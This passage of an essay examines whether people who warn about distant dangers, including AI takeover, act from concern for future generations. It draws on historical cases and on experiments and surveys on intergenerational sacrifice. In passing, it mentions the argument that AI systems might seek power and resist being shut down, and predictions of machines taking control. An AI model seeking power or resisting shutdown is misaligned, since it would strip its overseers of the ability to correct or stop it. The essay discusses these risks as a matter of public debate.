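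Scientists discussed the warning about mirror bacteria at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. Few defended making one, but they disagreed about which earlier steps to restrict. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and some chemists worry that broad restrictions would stop this research too. The warning came before anyone had built the technology or a company that depended on it, which makes a pause much easier than in AI.

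### What these cases leave out

People remember only a few such warnings. The mineral surveyor John Williams asked in 1789 what would happen to Britain's prosperity when the coal ran out. According to *From Jevons's Coal to Hubbert's Pimple*, hardly anyone noticed. Jevons gave a similar warning 76 years later, and people remember him partly because Mill and Gladstone quoted him. The novelist Samuel Butler's 1863 warning about machines read like satire at the time. Sakharov's paper got no public attention in the West when it came out, and would probably be obscure today if he hadn't become famous for other reasons.

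People who foresee a distant harm and say nothing leave even less evidence. Suppose ten people publicly warned about harm that would come after their deaths. They might be the only ten who foresaw it, or ten of a thousand who did. Concern for posterity would seem a strong motive in the first case and a weak one in the second, but the historical record would look almost the same. These cases can show that some people have raised such alarms, but not how often people who foresee such harm do so.

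It is also hard to tell what their motives were. We know that Jevons wanted attention because his private letters survive. From his book alone, he might seem to have been thinking only of posterity. Other authors may have had similar ambitions but left no record of them. Speakers also choose reasons that they expect to persuade their audience. Mill was trying to win a vote about the malt tax, and people not yet born could not contradict an appeal made on their behalf. But the appeal would have been pointless unless he thought that some members of Parliament cared about posterity or wanted to seem to care.

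Sakharov's arguments with Khrushchev are the best evidence of concern for future generations among these cases, because he had little to gain from arguing and his own risk from fallout was tiny. Jevons's ambition is the best evidence for the sceptics, but it doesn't rule out concern for posterity.

| Case | Age at the time | When the harm was expected | Stated motive | Cost or gain | What happened |
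|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jevons on coal, 1865 | 29 (died 1882) | Growth slows within a century | Duty to posterity | Fame, which helped him get a professorship | Coal use peaked in 1913, but other fuels replaced it |
| Mill on coal and debt, 1866 | 59 (died 1873) | Within three generations | Repaying predecessors by helping posterity | Little of either | Gladstone proposed to reduce the debt |
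| Sakharov on fallout, 1958 | 37 (died 1989) | A third of victims within two generations, the rest over about 8,000 years | Defencelessness of future generations | Risked his position by opposing Soviet tests | Partial test ban in 1963; estimate still plausible |
| Pauling on fallout, 1958 | 56 (died 1994) | From his own generation onwards | Health of the living and of children not yet born | Lost a post and risked prison; won the Nobel Peace Prize | Partial test ban in 1963 |
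| Arrhenius on warming, 1896 and 1908 | 37 in 1896 (died 1927) | Noticeable warming within centuries | No warning; expected benefits | Little of either | Warming came sooner and did harm |
| Callendar on warming, 1938 | 40 (died 1964) | Warming already under way | No warning; expected benefits | Little of either | Right about the warming, wrong about the benefits |
| Revelle on warming, 1957 | 48 (died 1991) | Coming decades | Mostly scientific interest at first | Support for his research | Measurements confirmed the rise in carbon dioxide |
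| Hansen on warming, 2009 | 68 | Mostly after his death | His grandchildren, and what they would think of him | Fame and prizes, but also arrests | Warming has continued |
| Heritable genome editing, 2015, 2019 and 2025 | Various | From the first edited children onwards | Safety of future generations and trust in gene therapy | Little cost; protects the field's reputation | Edited twins in 2018; start-ups in 2025 |
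| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Various | At least a decade away | Danger to people, animals and plants | Adamala gave up her project | Still under debate; nobody has made one |

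## Whom the people warning about AI say they fear for

People have written about machines taking over from humans for more than 160 years, and for the first hundred years almost none of them expected to live to see it. Their writing expresses surprisingly little concern for later generations, though it would be a good place to find that concern if it often moved people to raise alarms.

### When thinking machines seemed remote

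In 1863 Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent a letter about the evolution of machines to a Christchurch newspaper. He had been reading Darwin, and he argued that machines were improving so much faster than animals that people would become "the inferior race" in the course of ages. He demanded that readers destroy every machine immediately. Taken literally, the letter is a warning on behalf of very distant descendants, but Butler was playing with an idea. In the same letter he supposed that the machines would treat people as kindly as people treat their horses and dogs, and two years later, in the same newspaper, he described machines as extra limbs.

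It is harder to tell how serious the British mathematician Alan Turing was. In a BBC talk on 15 May 1951, preserved in *A Transcript of Turing's Lecture* (1951), he said that if machines came to think better than people, we would feel greatly humbled as a species, even if we could still turn off the power. He thought this would almost certainly happen within a thousand years if it happened at all, and called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a radio discussion programme in Manchester, he said we should expect machines to take control at some stage. He expected opposition from intellectuals who were afraid of losing their jobs.

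In *Facing AI extinction*, David Krueger cites Turing as a pioneer who cautioned people about AI. *Mocking AI Panic* reads Turing's remarks as dry jokes at the expense of people who were already nervous about "mechanical monsters". Both may be right, since people can joke about things they believe. But Turing didn't ask anyone to prevent anything, so he was predicting rather than raising an alarm.

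In May 1960, when he was 65, Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *Science* that a machine that learns can surprise its designers and act too fast for them to stop it, so they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. One of his examples was a machine that learns from war games how to fight a nuclear war, and wins on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart". Such a machine could have killed people who were already alive, so Wiener didn't need to mention their descendants.

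I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, gave the earliest date. He wrote in 1965, when he was 48, that people would probably build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the end of the century. He lived to be 92. He mostly thought of the machine as good news, and opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building it soon. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good changed his mind in old age. In a short account of his life written in 1998, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", and thought that competition between countries would make it impossible to prevent machines from taking over. He didn't campaign against it, presumably because he thought nothing could be done.

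### Joy, de Garis and Kissinger

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought of conscious robots as science fiction until 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil persuaded him that they might arrive fairly soon. In an article for *Wired* in April 2000, Joy wrote that he expected computers to match the power of the human brain by about 2030, and that he worried his own software might help to build our replacements. He asked scientists to give up some research, including some in genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He wrote mainly about the danger to the human species, but he was 45, young enough to have good reason to fear for himself as well.

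Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who was trying to build artificial brains, comes closer to fearing only for future generations. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that people would fight a war later this century over whether to build godlike machines, and that it would kill billions. He reportedly said that he would die in his bed but feared for his grandchildren. If the report is accurate, this concern was enough to make him speak out, yet he sided with those who wanted to build the machines and carried on with his own research.

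In June 2018, Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, then aged 95, wrote in *The Atlantic* that human society was unprepared for AI, and wondered whether people might one day face it as the Incas faced the Spanish. He asked the American government to set up a presidential commission on the subject. In the spring of 2023, shortly before he turned 100 and months before he died that November, he told *The Economist* that the United States and China had only five to ten years to learn to live with each other, largely because of AI.

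Kissinger wrote more about civilisation and international order than about anybody's children, and he can hardly have been trying to save his own life. But he published books on AI with well-known co-authors, and he had made his name in the 1950s by writing about nuclear weapons. He may have enjoyed being at the centre of another such debate, or wanted to be remembered for it.

### Hinton before and after 2023

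In 2015, Hinton was the keynote speaker at a meeting on AI at the Royal Society in London. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a conversation he had there with Nick Bostrom. Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070", when he would be 122, and thought that political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Asked whether people could control an AI, he said that less intelligent things did not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones.

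He uses much the same argument today. He had the same two children in 2015, so his love for them can't by itself explain why he began warning people eight years later.

Part of the explanation is that the danger came to seem closer. In 2023 he said he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but now expected it in 5 to 20. TechRadar quotes him saying that ten years earlier he hadn't believed "we'd get here". Fortune (2023) reported that, the day after news of his resignation, he told the BBC that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people but "soon may be".

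He had also changed his mind about how machines compare with brains. In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that this had taken "a eureka month or two". One cause was that Google's PaLM system could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long treated as a test of real understanding. The other was his work on running language models on low-power analogue hardware, which made him realise how much better digital systems are at sharing what they learn. Identical digital copies can study different data and then average their connection strengths, while people can pass on only a few bits a second by talking. MIT Sloan reported that he gave this change of mind and his age as reasons for leaving Google, and that he told a conference that week, "I'm sounding the alarm".

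Galchen (2024), in *Are We Doomed?*, describes a lecture Hinton gave to students in Chicago when he was 76. "I timed my life perfectly," he joked, because he was born just after the war and would die "before the end". The students laughed, though most were too young to remember the twentieth century.

He was more serious with Bartlett. He said that he was all right because he was 77 and would be "out of here soon", but that he didn't like to think about what could happen to his children, his younger friends, and his nephews and nieces and their children. He had no grandchildren. His precaution of spreading savings over several banks covers his children's money as well as his own. In October 2026 he told The Telegraph that he feared AI's future "because I have children", repeating what he had said at greater length the year before. Everyone he mentioned is already alive, so these remarks don't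 express concern for future generations.

His own stake may have grown, though. He told Bartlett that superintelligence would probably arrive in 10 to 20 years, though it could take 50. By the autumn of 2026, Mediafax reported, he thought that people would find out within a decade whether they could manage the risks. He also expected an accident comparable to Chernobyl by the end of 2027, which he, at 78, has a good chance of living to see. It might be an AI attack that causes a huge power cut or paralyses the financial system for a week, and he thought we could recover from it.

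### Bengio's grandson and everyone's children

Yoshua Bengio, then 59, told the US Senate in July 2023 that researchers used to think human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might arrive within a few years or decades. He had read arguments about losing control of AI years earlier, partly in a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He says he ignored them because researchers want to feel good about their work. In December 2025 he told Bartlett that he stopped ignoring them partly because of his love for his children and the thought that his very young grandson might not have a life in 20 years.

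Critics of people who warn about AI usually suspect them of exaggerating the danger out of self-interest. In Bengio's case, professional pride apparently made the danger harder to believe in, and love for his family made it easier. But love can also distort judgement, since a grandfather's fear may lead him to give the worst outcomes too much weight.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two American researchers, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The title appeals to the reader's own survival. Yudkowsky had similarly written in *Time* in March 2023 that everyone would die, including "children who did not choose this and did not do anything wrong".

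On the book's website, *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* says that most people just don't want AI to kill them or their family and friends. The authors share this concern, but they also care about how the universe turns out and about strange new minds that may exist one day. They even want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, once people understand how to do it well. They see no conflict between these aims, because backing off from superintelligence now would protect both their loved ones and the distant future. They left this discussion out of the book because the main argument doesn't depend on it.

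Yudkowsky and Soares address readers who think AI might deserve to replace us. They quote the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who imagined AI killing everyone and asked, "is it so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". They answer that an AI built in a hurry would probably fill the galaxies with things of no value. Someone who cares about the far future may therefore welcome or dread the end of humanity, depending on what they expect to come next.

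Joint letters reveal less about people's motives than interviews do. In March 2023, Bengio and thousands of others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. The letter asked whether we should risk losing control of "our civilization", without singling out any generation. A signature on "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter, is equally hard to interpret, because people can support the same request for different reasons.

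### Nearer dates or a more credible danger?

The table shows how old each person was and how old they would have been when they expected machines to overtake people or do great harm.

| Person and year | Age | When they expected it | Age they would have been | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | 27 | "In the course of ages" | Long dead | Mock alarm |
| Turing, 1951 | 38 | Within a thousand years, if at all | Probably long dead | Prediction |
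| Wiener, 1960 | 65 | No date, but some dangers were close | Possibly still in his sixties | Alarm |
| Good, 1965 | 48 | Probably by 2000 | Up to 84 | Prediction, mostly hopeful |
| Joy, 2000 | 45 | About 2030 | About 75 | Alarm |
| De Garis, 2005 | About 58 | Later this century | Probably over 100 | Alarm, but kept building |
| Hinton, 2015 | 67 | 2070 or later | At least 122 | Private doubts, but kept building |
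| Kissinger, 2023 | 99 | Five to ten years | 104 to 109 | Alarm |
| Hinton, 2023 | 75 | 5 to 20 years | 80 to 95 | Alarm |
| Bengio, 2023 | 59 | A few years or decades | From his sixties | Alarm |

People did raise more alarms as the predicted dates for advanced AI moved closer. We would expect this if they feared only for themselves, since Turing and Butler had nothing to lose personally and Joy and Bengio had a lot.

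However, a parent would follow the same pattern. Suppose a man who is 75 in 2023 has two children, both 31. If AI kills everyone in 2070, he will already be dead and his children would be 78. If each child has a 60% chance of living that long and would then have ten years left, they lose 12 expected years between them. If AI kills everyone in 2035 instead, he would be 87. With a 40% chance of living that long and five years left, he loses two expected years, while his children, at 43, lose almost 80 between them. The earlier date therefore raises his own expected loss by two years and his children's by more than 65, so an old man who becomes much more frightened when the date moves closer is probably frightened mainly for his children.

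For people who are not yet born, it hardly matters whether humanity ends in 2035 or 2070 if it could otherwise have lasted another million years. Someone who cared mainly about them should have been nearly as worried in 2015 as in 2023, if he thought the danger equally likely. This is a reason to doubt that concern for the unborn was Hinton's main motive.

It isn't conclusive, because an unselfish person may also have good reasons to wait. According to The New Yorker, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni had looked into the philosophical questions decades earlier and concluded that the problem was too remote to think about productively. In the terms of the earlier test, the stakes may have been just as high, but p, the chance that a warning would help, was close to zero. A warning in 1951 could have achieved little, because nobody knew how to build the machines in question.

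Some people may also have a personal stake in what happens after they die. Bostrom pays for membership of Alcor, an organization in Arizona that will freeze his body when he dies, in the hope that somebody can revive him. If he thinks this might work, he could fear a disaster in 2150 for his own sake.

It is also hard to separate how near the danger seems from how credible it seems, because the same evidence often suggests both. PaLM's explanation of a joke gave Hinton reason to think both that AI would surpass people and that it would do so soon, and Joy learned both in one conversation.

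Krueger had similar reasons for changing his mind. Before the 2012 breakthroughs in neural networks, he didn't expect human-level AI in his lifetime. He already knew the argument that AI systems might seek power and resist being shut down, but he assumed that researchers had good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he thought that their reasons were mainly cultural and historical. Earlier waves of excitement had ended in disappointment, so researchers had turned to narrower tasks such as driverless cars and stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. They dismissed outsiders who did ask, often without knowing their arguments. Krueger came to expect human-level AI in his lifetime, but he also lost his main reason for feeling safe, which would have alarmed him whether he feared for himself or for other people.

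Yudkowsky's case separates the two better. Around 2000, when he was about 20, he expected superintelligence within a few decades at most and wanted to build it as fast as possible, because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also be good. A few years later he decided this was wrong, and he has warned about AI ever since. He had expected superintelligence in his lifetime from the start, so what alarmed him was his new belief that it would be dangerous. Good's views changed in the same way, though he was more than 60 years older than Yudkowsky and did nothing about it.

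Hinton's case in 2015 suggests the opposite, because he already doubted that people could control AI but said little about it in public. He told Bartlett that he had been slow to see the risk, and that worrying about AI getting smarter than people had once seemed silly because neural networks were so primitive. He had an argument that AI was dangerous, but the danger probably didn't feel real to him until it seemed close.

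Believing in the danger seems to be necessary for alarm, and expecting it soon makes alarm much more likely. This is evidence against people having warned mainly for the sake of distant generations. It is only weak evidence for self-interest, because love of one's children would produce nearly the same pattern, and self-interest explains Kissinger's alarm poorly.

### How far to believe them

Interviewers partly shape what people say about their motives. Bartlett asked Hinton directly whether fear for his family was part of the reason for what he does. Hinton said "Yeah" and immediately argued for a huge effort on safety, which is a fairly weak admission of motive. The Telegraph asked whether he was afraid, not why he speaks in public. His mood also varies. The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead* quotes him in 2023 saying he had been unable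 to sleep for months, but Galchen found him cheerful less than a year later.

People also know less about their own motives than they think. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but when the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned its position. Someone who warns about AI can sincerely say she does it for her children and be wrong about how much praise matters to her.

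Audiences also like the answer "I have children", and they would think less of someone who said he warned about AI because he enjoyed being listened to. So we learn more from statements that don't flatter the speaker. Hinton told Bostrom that he continued his research because discovery was too sweet, and told Bartlett that he left Google partly because he was making more mistakes when he programmed. He could have made himself look better by saying that he resigned in protest. This candour gives us some reason to trust what he says about his children too.

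His earlier actions are better evidence. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, Hinton has a son with learning difficulties, and wanted several million dollars to be sure that his son "would never be out on the street". An academic salary wouldn't provide that, and an online course he taught for the purpose made no money. So at 65 he set up a company with two students, they auctioned it to the big technology firms, and he went to work for Google. He was probably thinking of the years after his death. This shows that he changed his career for the sake of someone who will probably outlive him, though it doesn't prove that he warns about AI for the same reason.

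## Experiments and surveys on acting for later generations

Interviews and letters can't easily show why someone gave a warning, because love, vanity and fear may all lead to the same speech. Experiments can distinguish these motives better, since the researcher decides who gains from a sacrifice and whether anyone will find out who made it. But they have mostly tested small sacrifices by ordinary people, which are very different from resigning from a job or campaigning for years.

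### A game in which only later players gain

In the intergenerational goods game, five strangers share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20 to exchange for money. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for another five people. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. Later players can't reward or punish earlier ones, so anyone who cares only about money should take 20.

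Hauser, Rand and colleagues, in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), started 20 of these pools with Americans recruited online. After each group, there was an 80% chance that another would follow, so a game lasted five groups on average. If every group took 50 units, the groups would earn 250 in total on average, compared with 100 if the first group took everything.

68% of players took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but the pools still emptied quickly. Only 4 of the 18 games that continued to a second group still had a full pool. Two had a full pool at the third group, and none did at the fourth. In most groups, a minority of the players took enough to empty the pool.

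If each of the five players takes either 10 or 20 units, one player taking 20 pushes the total over 50. If each has a 68% chance of taking 10, the chance that all five do so is 0.68⁵, or about 15%.

In another 20 games, each player proposed an amount, and everyone received the median, or middle, proposal. All 20 pools stayed full until their games ended. A selfish player would still propose 20, since he gains nothing by sparing the pool, but three moderate players can now outvote two greedy ones. If each player had the same 68% chance of being moderate as before, at least three of the five would be moderate about 81% of the time. The vote also made people more moderate. With 88% of them proposing 10 units or fewer, the figure rises to almost 99%. Hauser and colleagues think some people will hold back only if others do too, and a binding vote removes the worry of being the only one.

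A vote that bound only three of the five players worked much worse than one that bound everyone. In simulations of thousands of longer games, based on the players' real choices, 1.5% of the pools were still full after 15 groups under the partial vote, compared with 84% when the vote bound everyone.

This is encouraging for people who warn about AI to get governments to regulate it. They don't have to persuade the most reckless company to hold back if they can persuade enough voters to support a rule that binds it. But no election binds every country, and the partial vote suggests a few developers outside the rules could undo everyone else's restraint. Hauser and colleagues made the same point about the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that bound only some countries.

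### Small stakes and anonymous players

A player who took 10 units instead of 20 gave up about 50 cents. Someone who gives up 50 cents for strangers may not give up a career for them. Hauser and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who played similar games online for about $1 were roughly as generous as people who played in laboratories for ten times as much. This suggests that the results would hold for stakes of about $10, but it doesn't show that they would hold for $100,000.

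The later "generations" were also already alive. In *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior*, which describes a game based on Hauser's, the next generation was four people who took part about seven days later. Players could therefore care about the next group as they would about any strangers, without having a view on people who don't exist yet.

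On the other hand, the players were anonymous and had no reputation to win or lose, so their restraint is better evidence of unselfish concern than a public warning is. According to *Positive reputation for altruism toward future generations*, people think well of those who are generous to later generations, regardless of how much others alive today must give up. If this is true of warnings too, a person could win admiration by demanding sacrifices from other people, though a public warner also risks ridicule.

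A personal stake makes people more careful with the pool. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave some players a 50% chance of getting the pool back in the next generation. These players held back more, except when they could hear a recording of people chatting. Chang and colleagues hypothesize that the chatter made the group seem large, so players thought they were less likely to benefit. Hauser's players had no such stake, and two-thirds of them held back anyway. In these games, self-interest seems to add to concern for others without being necessary for it.

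### Writing about a legacy and thinking about death

Other researchers have tested whether strengthening particular motives makes people give more. For *How Will I Be Remembered?*, Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) recruited 312 Americans online and asked about half of them to write a short essay on what they wanted future generations to remember them for. The others wrote nothing. Everyone then answered questions about climate change and decided how much of a possible $10 bonus to give to an environmental charity.

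People who had written the essay gave $3.34 on average, compared with $2.31 for those who hadn't. Among the writers, 70% gave something, compared with 61% of the others. The writers also said they intended to do more for the environment over the next month, although the difference was only about a third of a point on a six-point scale.

The control group is a weakness, because spending six or seven minutes on any essay about being useful to others might have had the same effect. The instructions also asked people to think about the good they could do for future generations, such as the skills they would teach. The essay encouraged people both to want to be remembered and to want to leave something good behind, so we can't tell from the experiment which wish raised the donations. The researchers found only weak evidence that a stronger legacy motive explained the extra giving.

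The donations cost participants even less than they appear to. In a pilot study with 245 people, the researchers drew one winner, and only the winner's donation was real. If they did the same in the main experiment, each extra dollar promised to the charity cost a participant about a third of a cent on average.

Follow-up experiments by Zaval and colleagues suggested that thinking about a legacy changes behaviour only when people feel they have some control over the outcome. If so, appealing to people's legacy will do little to make them act for a cause they think is hopeless.

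Reminders of death seem to have a similar effect. Kimberly Wade-Benzoni of Duke University and her colleagues ran the main experiments, which the Association for Psychological Science's *Reminders of Mortality Increase Concern for Environmental Legacy* describes as evidence that such reminders may encourage people to consider future generations. Herbert reports in *Legacy in Mind* that volunteers were normally reluctant to share with future people, but thinking about death reversed this. He attributes their generosity to a hope of connecting with those who inherit the future and living on through them.

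If people cared only about their own lives, a reminder that they will die should make them less interested in what comes afterwards, not more. But the hope of living on through others is close to the legacy motive, so the result is weaker evidence of impartial concern. The finding also comes from brief reminders, and a man of 78 who jokes about his own death in lectures has presumably thought about it for years and may react differently.

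According to Zaval and colleagues, Wade-Benzoni also found that people cared more about their legacy when they thought of global warming as a burden on future generations than when they thought about it in terms of benefits. Warnings about AI usually describe a burden too.

People may also be more generous to the next generation if the previous one was generous to them. Mill thought we should repay the dead this way. Hauser and colleagues mention earlier research in which altruism depended on what previous generations had done. But gratitude doesn't seem to be necessary. The first group in each of their own games had no predecessors to thank, and all 20 first groups that voted left enough for the next one.

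### How many later lives for one life now?

Surveys can cover much larger stakes than experiments because nobody has to pay. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, asked people in about 3,000 American households to choose between two pollution programmes that cost the same. For example, one would save 100 lives now and the other 200 lives in 25 years. They then repeated the question with different numbers.

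The median respondent valued saving one person today as much as saving six people in 25 years or about 45 people in 100 years. Forty-seven percent preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 in 100 years. About a tenth chose to save people later even when that meant saving fewer.

People may care more about later generations than this result suggests, judging by the reasons they gave. In a survey of the Washington area, 31% of those who always chose to save lives today said better technology would save people in the future, and 15% said the future was uncertain. Another 32% said one should live day by day. Only about 7% said the life they saved might be their own, or that their family was alive now.

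The point about technology is a reason to think later people will need less help, not that their lives matter less. It also applies poorly to extinction, because nobody would be left to invent a remedy.

The wording of the question strongly affects the answers. Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, put several versions of it to 401 people. People who chose between two programmes favoured present lives more than people who stated how many future lives would equal a given number today. Many of the versions revealed no preference for the present generation. In one, 80% chose to save 100 lives in each of three generations rather than 300 in their own.

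In *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?*, Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017) adapted this question for a survey of nearly 10,000 British adults. One version offered three health policies that would each save 6 million lives.

| Policy | Lives saved in your generation | In your children's generation | In your grandchildren's generation | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
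| A | 3 million | 2 million | 1 million | 13% |
| B | None | 3 million | 3 million | 26% |
| C | 2 million | 2 million | 2 million | 54% |

The remaining 8% had no preference. Graham and colleagues worried that people chose C only because equal shares sounded fair, so in another version they changed C to save 1, 2 and 3 million lives. Support for A rose to 23%, but 51% still chose C. When they asked about preventing floods instead of saving lives, support for A was around 30%.

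C was almost as popular after the change, which is a little suspicious. It lies between A and B in both versions, and some people probably like a compromise whatever is in it. Interviewers also asked these questions face to face, and people may be embarrassed to tell a stranger that they would rather save their own generation than their grandchildren's. However, about a quarter of people chose B, which would save nobody in their own generation, and a liking for compromise can't explain that choice.

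### A direct test of whether one's own lifetime matters

People may prefer earlier benefits because they expect to be alive to enjoy them. If so, their support for a policy should drop sharply once its benefits would come after their death. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, looked for this drop in a survey of 2,405 British adults in April 2023. Each person made eight choices between pairs of invented policies that would save lives. The policies differed in cost, number of lives saved and timing of benefits.

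Some people read that a policy's benefits would come within their lifetime, shortly after their death or long after it. They were 8 percentage points less likely to choose a policy whose benefits came shortly after their death than one whose benefits came within their lifetime. The likelihood fell by another 6 points, or 14 in total, when the benefits came long after their death. Barnfield concluded that people prefer earlier benefits but show no special preference for benefits they will live to see.

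Respondents cared more about how many lives a policy would save than when it would save them, and they much preferred saving 100,000 lives in the distant future to saving a few hundred soon. The policies were hypothetical and respondents gave up nothing to support them, so the survey doesn't show that they would make sacrifices for later generations. But it counts against the idea that people lose interest in benefits they don't expect to live to see.

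### Parents and older people

If self-interest shaped the answers to such questions, older people should care less about distant benefits. The evidence for this is mixed. In Cropper and colleagues' survey, the number of lives in 25 years that people considered equal to one life today was about a fifth higher for someone ten years older. Graham and colleagues also found that older people were somewhat more likely to favour their own generation. But Barnfield cites two experiments on policies with delayed benefits in which age made no difference to how much people disliked the delay.

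The evidence on parents seems contradictory. Americans with a child at home gave less weight than other people to lives 25 years or more in the future, and would have wanted about 44% more lives in 25 years in exchange for one today. In Britain, people who had never been responsible for a child were more likely to favour their own generation when policies saved lives, but not when policies prevented floods.

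Both results make sense if parents are thinking about their own children. A mother in the American survey who wanted to protect her six-year-old would choose to save lives now, because in 25 years he would be an adult. The British question described the later beneficiaries as "your children's generation", which would give a mother like her a reason to choose the later benefits. Parenthood may therefore make people care more about the periods that matter to their children without making them care more about the distant future.

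None of these surveys asked about AI, but parents' answers to a question about it would probably depend on the date of the harm in the same way. A mother who says she is worried about AI might be thinking about her own job, her son's job or the end of the world. To find out whom she fears for, a pollster would have to ask about harm at several dates, including some after her children's deaths.

### Do people think extinction is uniquely bad?

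In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess that most people would disagree with him about extinction. They used catastrophes that kill 80% and 100% of people, and counted someone as finding extinction uniquely bad if she thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from no deaths to 80%.

Participants received different versions of the question. One was about zebras instead of humans, and another about a catastrophe that leaves people unable to have children but kills nobody. In a third, participants were reminded that humanity could have a long future if it survived, and in a fourth they were told that this future would be extremely good. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad among participants who ranked having no catastrophe as the best outcome and extinction as the worst.

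| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| Infertility instead of death | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| A long and extremely good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The results were similar in all three groups, although the effect of the infertility version was too small among Americans to rule out chance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the victims of the catastrophe and forget about the long-term consequences. This seems right, but a reminder of the future also suggests to participants what the researchers consider important, and some may have answered accordingly.

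The infertility version resembles the world without children that Scheffler imagined. Even in that version, most people thought a rise in infertility from zero to 80% was worse than a rise from 80% to 100%, which would end humanity. Unlike the people in Scheffler's scenario, they weren't living through it, but their answers give little support to the idea that the survival of humanity comes first for most of us.

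Someone who warns about AI mainly for the sake of people not yet born therefore can't assume her audience has the same loss in mind. When she says "extinction", most people will probably think of 8 billion deaths. That may be enough to persuade them, but it gives them almost as much reason to prevent a disaster that killed nearly everyone but that humanity survived.

More recently, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed people in the United States and China about extinction from any cause. About two-thirds of American and 70% of Chinese respondents thought extinction within 100 years would be bad. When people were asked why it would be bad, the reasons they endorsed most strongly included a duty to protect future generations, the loss of human progress, and the pain of those who die. So people accept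 this duty when it is listed, even if few think of it unprompted.

Respondents also took the risk of extinction fairly seriously. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese respondent put it at 15%. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. But when another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

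One possible explanation is that people don't think extinction is likely enough. The median American said the chance would have to be 30% before it became the top priority, so even Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% would be too low. Coleman and colleagues tried to lower this threshold by asking some people how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be to become the top priority, before asking about humanity. This reduced the median threshold from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't change how people ranked extinction against other issues. Training people for 10 to 15 minutes to multiply the chance of a disaster by its size didn't change the ranking either.

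Warning people about AI may therefore convince them that the risk is higher than they thought without making them want to do more about it. Many people also doubt that individuals can do much. Asked to rate ability to reduce the risk of extinction on a scale from 1 to 7, Americans gave governments 5.8, influential individuals 3.9 and ordinary citizens 3.0. A person who agrees with these ratings could care a great deal about later generations and still see little point in warning anyone herself, unless she thought a government would listen.
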